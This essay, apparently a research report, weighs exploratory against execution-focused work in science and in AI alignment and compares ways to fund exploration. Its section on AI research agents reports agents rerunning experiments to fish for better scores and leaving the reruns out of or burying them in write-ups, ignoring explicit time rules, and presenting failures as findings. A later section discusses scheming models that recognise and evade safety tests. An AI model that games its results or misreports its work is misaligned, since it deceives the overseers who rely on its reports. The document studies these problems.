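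The critics have shown that the estimated size of the decline is unreliable, but not that there was no decline. Their objections also affect part of Chu and Evans's study, which used the same measure to estimate that the share of papers with a positive score falls from 49 per cent in small fields to 13 per cent in the largest. The rankings of famous papers do not depend on this measure.

*Below the Surface* (2026) cites an estimate that American research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Even if everyone accepted this decline, it could have several causes, including longer training and larger teams. The paper also acknowledges that some fields may be mature, and lists recent fundamental advances in biology, astronomy, mathematics and AI.

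### Newcomers after a death

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used an algorithm to identify 3,076 small subfields around these scientists' recent papers, based on keywords, titles and abstracts. They then compared how publication changed in these subfields and in 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive.

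After a scientist's death, the number of papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. The increase was largest, at about 38 per cent, for papers that ranked among the most-cited 1 per cent, and there was no clear change in those with few citations. Most of the additional authors were new to the subfield. They worked on its central questions but brought in more recent ideas from elsewhere.

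The stars apparently had not kept these outsiders away by controlling funding or journals, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on government funding panels and another three had been journal editors. The increase was concentrated in the subfields of the most eminent stars, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in that scientist's own subject. The increase also tended to be smaller where researchers worked closely together or where the star's co-authors sat on funding panels, though these comparisons are less certain.

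A settled field can therefore also lose researchers who would have joined it but never did, and counts of departures won't include them. But the newcomers did not publish more in total than before. They wrote fewer papers on other subjects, so some of the subfield's gain came at the expense of other subfields. Azoulay and colleagues draw no policy conclusions, and suggest that gatekeeping may help a young field build up shared assumptions and methods. Their evidence comes only from biomedicine, where scientists can often change subject without needing equipment such as a telescope or a particle accelerator.

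### People, questions and skills

When exploratory researchers leave, a field can lose the people, the questions they were asking and the skills they used. The people are often the easiest to recover, if someone pays them and not too much time has passed. Demski and several other agent foundations researchers were working together again within about two years of leaving MIRI. But some researchers who leave take up other careers and don't come back.

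Researchers can return to an abandoned question if somebody has written it down. Held could ask climate scientists to return to simple models because the old papers still explained what those models were for. But students first learn the problems their field has settled on, and may never discover that there were others. Researchers who do return to a question may also ask it in a new form. Developmental biologists recovered many of the embryologists' problems, but approached them through genes. Unpublished questions are much more likely to be lost. If a group keeps its research secret, as MIRI did for several years, its unfinished ideas can disappear when its members leave.

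Skills are usually the hardest to recover, because people cannot put everything they know how to do into words. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from published accounts alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Azoulay and colleagues note that this kind of unwritten knowledge may let a close-knit team control who enters its field. A skill can also vanish when the last team that has it breaks up, and later researchers have to rediscover it by trial and error.

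A skill can survive outside the field that abandoned it. Félix d'Herelle treated infections with phages. Most Western doctors gave up this treatment once they had antibiotics, and molecular biologists had no use for it. Doctors grew interested again as bacteria became resistant to antibiotics, and they could learn from an institute in Tbilisi, Georgia, where d'Herelle had worked in the 1930s and the staff had kept collecting phages and treating patients with them.

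## Whether AI research agents explore or only execute

A field that has lost its exploratory researchers might hope to replace them with AI agents, which are language models that can search the literature, write code and run experiments for hours or days with little help. AI companies already intend to use them for alignment research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built the equivalent of a research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and hopes it will help to solve alignment.

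If agents are much better at execution than at exploration, they will mostly speed up the agendas people give them. This would suit a field with sound methods. But alignment researchers disagree about what would count as a solution, so thousands of agents could do a great deal of work on a mistaken agenda.

### What companies delegate

By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. Very little of the agents' text was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 23 per cent without help in March and 46 per cent in October. Researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate.

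In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed for the model GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that they would stay better than the agents at coming up with ideas.

Anthropic described a different division of labour in June. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports Anthropic as saying that its model Claude could handle the incremental work between paradigm shifts, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. The two companies may be counting different things, since a decision about direction could mean choosing the next experiment or the next research programme.

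The best outside evidence on speed comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and nobody knows how far the result applies to research with less clear goals.

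Faster execution also makes the choice of direction more important. Suppose a team spends 20 per cent of a project's time deciding what to do and 80 per cent doing it. If agents do the work ten times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, and deciding takes up 0.2/0.28 ≈ 71 per cent of that.

### How far agents' ideas stray

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared agents' ideas with human papers in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power. They gave an agent five related papers and asked it for a new research idea. They used five language models and five frameworks, which are procedures for prompting a model and revising its answers. One framework had several agents debate their proposals, and another ran tournaments between hypotheses. All five frameworks included instructions to produce novel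 ideas. The agents produced 219,655 ideas in total.

As in Bao and colleagues' study of persistence, a language model turned each text into a list of numbers. The distance between two texts with lists *u* and *v* is

distance = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction.

| Measure | Agents' ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
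| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's frontier keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The human papers in the first row are the starting papers. In the other rows they are follow-on papers, which cite at least one starting paper. Frontier keywords are the most frequent 10 per cent of keywords in the field's papers from the following year.

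Some of these gaps come from the study's design. A human author may cite a starting paper only in passing, whereas the agents had to begin from all five. The human authors could also read work published after the starting papers, but the agents could not search for it. Covering frontier keywords is also a doubtful sign of exploration, because those keywords are by definition the popular ones and an unusual idea might include none of them. The citation score for an agent's idea is the average for the 20 most similar human papers, and that average only weakly predicts a paper's own citations (a correlation of 0.155).

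The first row is more convincing because it compares equal numbers of ideas and papers from the same areas. Agents' ideas were more alike than human papers in every field except mathematics, 11 of the 12. Using several models closed only about a third of the gap, with an average distance of 0.570 between ideas from different models. Agents that share a model may therefore crowd onto one approach, as Kitcher's six chemists would if each chose the more promising method.

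Tang and Yang also separated each idea into a question and its methods. Only 10.5 per cent of ideas contained a question that was missing from the starting papers, while 90.4 per cent contained a new method. This looks like execution, or at most exploration of methods. But the main results include no comparable figure for people, and Kuhn would have expected most human papers in a settled field to keep an existing question too.

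Four of the five models were fairly small and open. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, produced ideas with about the same citation score as the human papers, but its ideas were even more alike than the smaller models'. More capable models have since appeared, so the study is better evidence of how agents built on those five models behave than of a permanent limit.

### Whole research projects

A study of ideas alone would miss an agent that might propose a good idea and then abandon it for bad reasons. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested agents on whole projects, using the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions by human researchers. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, internet access, $3,000 of credit for using the model and further credit for experiments. Those researchers then graded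 its paper as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had proposed directions much like those of the human authors. But they tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, found no effect and reported the failures as substantive findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. They ignored explicit rules about how much time to spend on exploration, and they finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

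The agents also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human authors later made and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods.

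In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) used a more objective standard. Their group, Epoch AI, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access. At best, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training. This fell to 15 per cent after Owen and Bye adjusted for time and excluded gains from repeated runs, and most of what remained seemed to come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

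When the agents got stuck, both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its own. Newer models that had probably seen the human method still failed to match it. One of them, Fable 5.1, tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. So these agents had trouble with execution too, at least when a good idea needed patience before it worked.

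Models have scored higher in later tests but have not yet shown that they can work independently and reliably. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on their organisation's work, including planning research projects. The best two averaged 65 per cent by the standards Epoch applies to its staff, whereas AI had failed every task in a smaller trial in February. The average includes tasks such as graphic design, so it is a weak measure of planning ability.

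Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) comes closer to testing exploration, because agents have to decide for themselves how to measure progress. They get 12 hours on each of 25 open problems in machine learning, and a hidden test scores the result. In November, none of five leading models reached the benchmark's high-performance level on any problem. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 0.523. Twelve hours is very little time for open-ended research, and the score would be easier to interpret alongside scores from people working under the same conditions.

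### Problems with checkable answers

In the same year, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. On 6 October OpenAI released a collection of new results from an internal model, many with proofs that a computer can check. Repeating what mathematicians already knew could not have produced these results, so AI does more than execute.

What mathematicians supply in such cases is the question. They have stated it exactly and agree on what a solution would be, which lets agents explore methods very widely. Suppose each attempt at a proof has one chance in 1,000 of being right. The chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts is right is

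1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995 per cent,

and a proof checker will find it among the failures. Now suppose the agents are writing arguments that a safety method will work on future systems, and human reviewers accept every sound argument but also 5 per cent of the unsound ones. About 10 of the 10,000 arguments are sound, and reviewers accept about 500 unsound ones along with them. Only 2 per cent of the accepted arguments are then sound, and running more agents does not raise that share.

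Even in mathematics, people have to check whatever has no formal proof. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them, because a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI revised fourteen others the same day.

Researchers can also score progress in some parts of alignment research. Kirgis and colleagues list an experiment in which parallel agents looked for better ways to train a stronger model under a weaker model's supervision, and did better than human researchers. This setting is a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The agents could make progress because researchers had already devised the stand-in and a way to score it, but the score does not measure whether the stand-in resembles the real problem.

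*An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a similar pattern in engineering. An AI method beat the best human versions of a piece of code used in AlphaFold by more than 15 per cent, and the engineers who set the task called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". By contrast, the essay credits people with deeper contributions such as Muon, a training technique from original research that cut the time needed to train a small language model by 21 per cent. Codex's part in GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that this division may not last.

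### Errors that surface too late

Most sciences can tolerate poor judgement because later work exposes it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, but experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity later led physicists to abandon the idea. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment researchers cannot count on later correction, because if they wrongly conclude that a very capable system is safe, its developers may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

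Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps to show that the next is safe. Each stage produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. They think the plan could fail even if the agents doing the research are not scheming, because it depends on "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success. People can easily judge some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but their judgement on others is systematically wrong. On those tasks, training on human approval, as in RLHF, rewards the mistakes that people miss.

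One such task is deciding how much an experiment on today's models reveals about a future one. Another is combining evidence from tests that share weaknesses. Suppose three tests each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a scheming model. If their failures are independent, all three miss it 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1³). But if half of each test's failures come from one shared mistake, such as assuming that the model cannot recognise a test, all three miss it at least 5 per cent of the time. If researchers began with a 10 per cent suspicion of scheming, and an honest model always passes, three passes should lower that suspicion to about 1 in 180. Treating the tests as independent would lower it to about 1 in 9,000, even if each test was run correctly.

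Human researchers make both kinds of mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect agents to do worse. Agents that share training and data may share errors, they may make errors that reviewers don't know to look for, and they can produce more evidence than anyone can read. Tang and Yang found that agents' ideas cluster, which fits the first reason, though similar ideas need not contain the same errors.

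So far, people have caught the known errors fairly easily. Owen and Bye discovered the repeated runs, and the AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study were not fooled by weak papers. This is evidence against the more pessimistic versions of the argument. But Owen and Bye had a score and a human method to compare against, and the reviewers knew what a good conference paper looks like. Nobody has a comparable standard for judging a claim that a future system will not deceive its developers.

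Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that good judgement carries over to tasks that people can't check, but they could not directly test whether it had. They could also use scalable oversight, for example by breaking a hard judgement into smaller ones. Existing methods of this kind, such as debate, have no good way to account for errors that the smaller judgements share.

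Their list of hard-to-supervise tasks also includes deciding which research directions deserve resources. Later in the plan, agents would propose new paradigms and measures of success, while people would evaluate the results much as a funding body evaluates work it has paid for. An agent could then be good at exploration without people being able to tell.

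## How alignment research could be organised

People cannot yet rely on AI agents to explore well, so they still have to decide how much of alignment research should be exploration. Researchers and funders disagree, mostly because they disagree about how much time is left and how well anyone understands the problem. The choice also involves far more money than it used to. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

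### Scaling a few agendas

Jan Leike, formerly of OpenAI's Superalignment team, is a prominent advocate of scaling up what the field already has. In episode 24 of the AXRP podcast (2023), he discussed the team's plan to build a trustworthy AI researcher about as capable as a human one, then use it to solve the rest of alignment. He told 80,000 Hours that evaluating research is easier than producing it, so people could supervise far more work than they could do themselves. In January 2026 he argued in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable, although some earlier models had cheated on tests and lied.

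The best argument for this position is that if superintelligence arrives within a few years, an approach that takes ten years to develop will be too late. Many newcomers can also join an agenda with agreed methods, whereas an exploratory researcher often cannot say what a second person should do. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent. His estimate supports putting more effort into safety, but not necessarily concentrating it on a few agendas.

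The wiki page *Jan Leike* quotes the main objection to Leike's plan, from the blog Astral Codex Ten. The blogger agrees that the plan is the best hope, but points out that it depends on today's alignment being deep rather than shallow. It also requires an AI simple enough to align fully yet clever enough to do useful research on superintelligence. And evaluating work is no easier than producing it for the fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe, where people's judgement is systematically wrong.

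### Keeping several bets open

Others want to protect exploratory research because the field may have misdescribed the problem. If it has, more staff would only produce more work on the wrong problem, much as better theorem provers would not have corrected the Orange Book's definition of security.

Resolution is the best-funded attempt to act on this view. Its founders don't know of any single approach that is highly likely to succeed, so they plan to pursue many at once, with 40 to 80 staff within two years. They want these approaches in one organisation because results in one area can fill gaps in another. For example, a theorist might prove that two AI systems debating each other will behave safely once neither can gain by changing its strategy. The proof only helps if training reaches that point, and researchers who study how networks learn may be able to find out whether it does. Groups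 that exchange ideas only every six months would get few chances to combine results like these before superintelligence arrives.

March's simulation suggests that people who learn from one another quickly may also agree too soon. Resolution's founders hope to preserve variety by giving each research director substantial control over hiring and research direction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that any such arrangement will be enough to align superintelligence. In an August debate, he told Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, that he expects the task to be beyond current human institutions (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). If he is right, how researchers divide themselves between agendas matters much less than whether governments delay superintelligence.

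### Several paradigms, or agreement on assumptions

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, has proposed a looser common structure that leaves room for several paradigms. Some researchers would define the problem's key terms, especially "AI" and "well-behaved". Others would work out what those definitions imply, and others would try to solve the problem as defined. Shimi thinks adopting a single paradigm is risky, because one about an abstraction such as agency may take decades to produce anything useful, and one based on a particular definition of the problem may rest on the wrong definition.

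Shimi's proposed structure helps to locate disagreements. Many people who work on making chatbots reliable have large neural networks in mind, as do people who fear an AI takeover, but the two groups mean different things by "well-behaved". Better experiments on today's chatbots will not settle this difference. Readers fairly objected that the proposal was too abstract to tell anyone what to do differently, but a funder could use it to check whether anybody is still working on definitions.

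A related proposal is for researchers to agree on assumptions before methods. They would need to agree only on whether an agenda would help if it succeeded, not on which agenda is best. In most sciences, an experiment can decide between rival theories because they predict different results. Rival alignment agendas, however, may differ only in what they predict about systems nobody has built, so years of good work within each may not bring their supporters closer to agreement.

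The founders of RESI, a new institute, include cryptographers and want to begin with exact definitions of safety and explicit assumptions. Cryptographers specify what an attacker can do and what counts as a break-in, then try to prove that a design is secure or that no design can be. But RESI's *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence* adds that definitions and designs develop together in cryptography, because a new design may reveal the right concept.

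The historical cases also suggest that alignment researchers need not wait for full agreement. Phage and speech researchers made progress while they still disagreed about theory. Stating assumptions is much easier than agreeing on them. Yudkowsky and Irving began their debate by taking turns to state beliefs they thought the other might reject, and raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly they disagreed.

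### Shared rules of evidence

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes rules for claims and leaves researchers free to choose their topics. Its eight principles cover matters such as releasing data, reporting failures, independent checks and keeping a list of known uncertainties. The requirements increase with the stakes. Exploratory researchers would only have to label conjectures, keep a simple list of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Anyone who claimed that a method reduces the risk of catastrophe or deception would need an independent team to repeat the work or try to break it. All the rules would apply to claims that companies or governments use to justify releasing a system.

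In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside attempt to break its main claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. The measure also misses later checks, because a paper usually can't cite a replication that came after it. In a separate audit of eight influential papers, Navaie describes the scores for independent verification as near zero in every group, but the audit's own figures average about 0.6 out of 2 because several papers earned partial credit.

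A laboratory that adopted the rules alone would be at a disadvantage to its competitors. Navaie therefore suggests that conferences require the rules, that regulators build them into existing standards, or that funders spend 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets on teams that try to refute prominent claims. If some of the claims to check were drawn by lottery, researchers could not steer the teams towards their strongest work.

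The funders' route seems the best place to start. It could involve $50 million to $100 million a year at Coefficient Giving's expected rate of spending, and funders could begin without waiting for companies to agree. Regulation would be riskier because, as Navaie acknowledges, nobody has yet shown that following the rules improves research. The Orange Book was premature in the same way, although Navaie's rules specify what evidence is required and leave the design open.

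### How many people should explore?

An invented example shows what the disagreement about exploration depends on. Suppose the field's main agenda has a 30 per cent chance of success. Moving a tenth of its staff to exploration lowers this to 29 per cent, but gives a 5 per cent chance of finding a new approach that works 80 per cent of the time. If the field finds one, it switches to it. The overall chance of success becomes

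0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.29 = 0.3155,

a gain of about 1.6 percentage points. Now suppose a shorter deadline leaves only a 1 per cent chance of finding a new approach. The overall chance is then 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.29 = 0.2951, so the move loses about half a point.

More generally, let *q* be the chance of finding a new approach, *s* its chance of working, *m* the main agenda's chance after the move, and *c* the amount that the main agenda lost. The move changes the overall chance by

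*q*(*s* − *m*) − *c*.

If the other numbers keep their original values, it is worthwhile when *q* is above 0.01/0.51, or about 2 per cent. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Effect of the move, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | +1.55 |
| The chance of finding a new approach is 1%, not 5% | −0.49 |
| The main agenda loses 3 points, not 1 | −0.35 |
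| The new approach works 50% of the time, not 80% | +0.05 |
| The main agenda starts at 60%, not 30% | +0.05 |
| The field adopts a new approach only 40% of the time | +0.02 |
| The explorers are extra recruits, so the main agenda loses nothing | +2.50 |

The main agenda would lose 3 points if every tenth of its staff contributed equally. The original figure of 1 point rests on Kitcher's assumption that each extra person on an agenda adds less than the one before. The row with a 60 per cent starting chance shows why someone as optimistic as Leike might see little reason to move people, even without a short deadline. The adoption row shows that exploration is worth little if the field cannot recognise a good new idea.

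The last row may be closest to the present situation. When money is growing quickly, funders can pay for exploration by people who would not otherwise have worked on alignment. Coefficient Giving, for example, approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. But Resolution's founders say that experienced researchers are scarce and that they may be recruiting the same people as other new organisations. Exploration can therefore still take people who would otherwise have led teams on the main agenda.

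### How alignment differs from the earlier fields

Any laboratory could grow phages, but companies control access to the strongest AI models. Resolution's founders expect some of these models to stay unavailable to most outsiders for long periods, and think companies may share them only with organisations that have invested heavily in security. Small groups can still do mathematical work or experiment on open models, but to study behaviour that appears only in the strongest models, they will need help from a company or a larger organisation.

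Language models also change every year. The worm species that Brenner chose in the 1960s had not changed when his colleagues mapped it in the 1980s, and the maps stayed useful for decades. Twenty years spent describing one language model would produce a complete description of a model that nobody used any more. The worm project therefore supports long-term funding for alignment concepts and tools more than it supports long-term funding to describe a single system.

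Finally, some mistakes in alignment may be impossible to correct, as Bowkis and colleagues warn, whereas nobody came to harm because Brenner failed to foresee split genes. This risk is a good reason to have people outside an agenda test its assumptions before anyone relies on them for an irreversible decision. It doesn't show that exploration is better than execution, since delay could also be dangerous.

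### Ways to pay for exploration

Five arrangements could support exploratory work or check that an agenda still makes sense.

| Arrangement | Cost | Record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long grants to individuals | One salary for many years | A few famous successes | Funders have to choose the right people |
| Separate teams in AI laboratories | Salaries and a lot of computing | OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months | The company can redirect or close them |
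| Government programmes | Usually under £1 million a project | Too recent to judge | A second round may never come |
| Training fellowships | A stipend, computing and mentors' time | Many fellows stay in the field | Fellows mostly learn existing agendas |
| Scheduled reviews | Experts' time and some experiments | A strong precedent in climate science | Reviewers may share the agenda's assumptions |

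Brenner's two decades of support are the best historical argument for long grants to individuals, though his laboratory had already earned an exceptional reputation. Alignment funders have some experience of flexible grants. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* recalls that early grantees had a lot of freedom because hardly anyone knew which approaches were best. In 2019 the foundation gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, now a large training programme. The funder chose this example itself, so it does not show how often such grants succeed.

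Individuals can now get money quickly, but usually not for long. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists a fund that gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, and a platform called Manifund that can make grants within days. EA Funds is setting up a Transformative AI Fund with full-time staff. Even the top grant of $200,000 would pay a researcher $100,000 a year for only two years. A hundred ten-year grants of $150,000 a year each would cost $15 million a year, about 1.5 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, so money is not the main obstacle. Coefficient Giving says it is short of staff time, and choosing a hundred people to trust for a decade would take a great deal of it.

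**Separate teams in AI laboratories.** These teams have the easiest access to models, but a company can change its priorities. OpenAI publicly promised its Superalignment team computing power, then disbanded the team less than a year later. Resolution's founders decided against joining a laboratory, partly because urgent work there draws people away from other approaches. They also want to be free to raise the alarm if they find only obstacles.

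Independence also has drawbacks. Resolution depends on a single funder for now, though its grant includes a small budget for supporting research elsewhere. It does not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and its founders admit that this could reduce opportunities for beginners. Other new organisations may fill some of the gap. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites people to found ambitious safety initiatives. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offered grants, computing and offices in San Francisco and Berlin, with applications due by 31 October 2026, but gave priority to projects built around AI.

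**Government programmes.** UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two broad goals for the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran, without prescribing a method: to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and to design systems that do not try. The project's 60 grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes winners as varied as economists who study incentives and Stanford researchers who want to make the results of training more predictable. Some of the money came from companies that develop AI. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund, and Anthropic and Microsoft also contributed.

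The programme's weakness is continuity. In February AISI said that a second round would open in the summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though other academic grants would follow. Another AISI scheme, the Challenge Fund, was designed to award up to £200,000 per project. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, the institute normally pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on their milestones. This protects public money, but it suits researchers who can define their milestones in advance.

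The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which also contributed to the Alignment Project, gives a programme director a large budget to pursue one ambitious idea, as does the American agency that inspired it. Its Safeguarded AI programme, for instance, set out to develop mathematical guarantees for AI systems. This model can support an unfashionable approach on a scale that small grants cannot, but it relies heavily on the director's judgement.

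**Training fellowships.** Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, which compiles figures from other sources, reports that MATS trains more than 100 people a year and that 78 per cent of its alumni work on alignment. It also reports that Anthropic's fellowship pays $2,100 a week and that the company hires at least 40 per cent of its fellows. These figures show that fellowships recruit people, as the phage course did, but they don't measure whether the recruits bring new ideas. Selection may work against new ideas. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes places with Coefficient Giving's grantmaking team, lists relevant papers, earlier mentorship programmes and jobs in the field as examples of suitable background. Fellowships could support exploration better if they kept some places for people with their own agendas and paid them for longer. Resolution's founders have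 asked for ideas about such posts, which would be similar to postdoctoral positions.

**Scheduled reviews.** A funder making a large grant could ask the researchers to list the assumptions their agenda depends on and the results that would make them doubt each one. On a fixed date, people from outside the agenda would check the assumptions against the evidence. The Charney panel did something similar when it checked two large climate models against simpler ones. Reviewers of sparse autoencoder research in mid-2024 could have demanded the comparison with a linear probe that Google DeepMind's team did not report until March 2025.

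Reviews can also do damage. A panel that asks only for results would end most exploratory work, which needs the patience Lakatos recommended. It would be fairer to ask whether the researchers have tested their assumptions, and how many more people and how much more money depend on those assumptions than at the last review.
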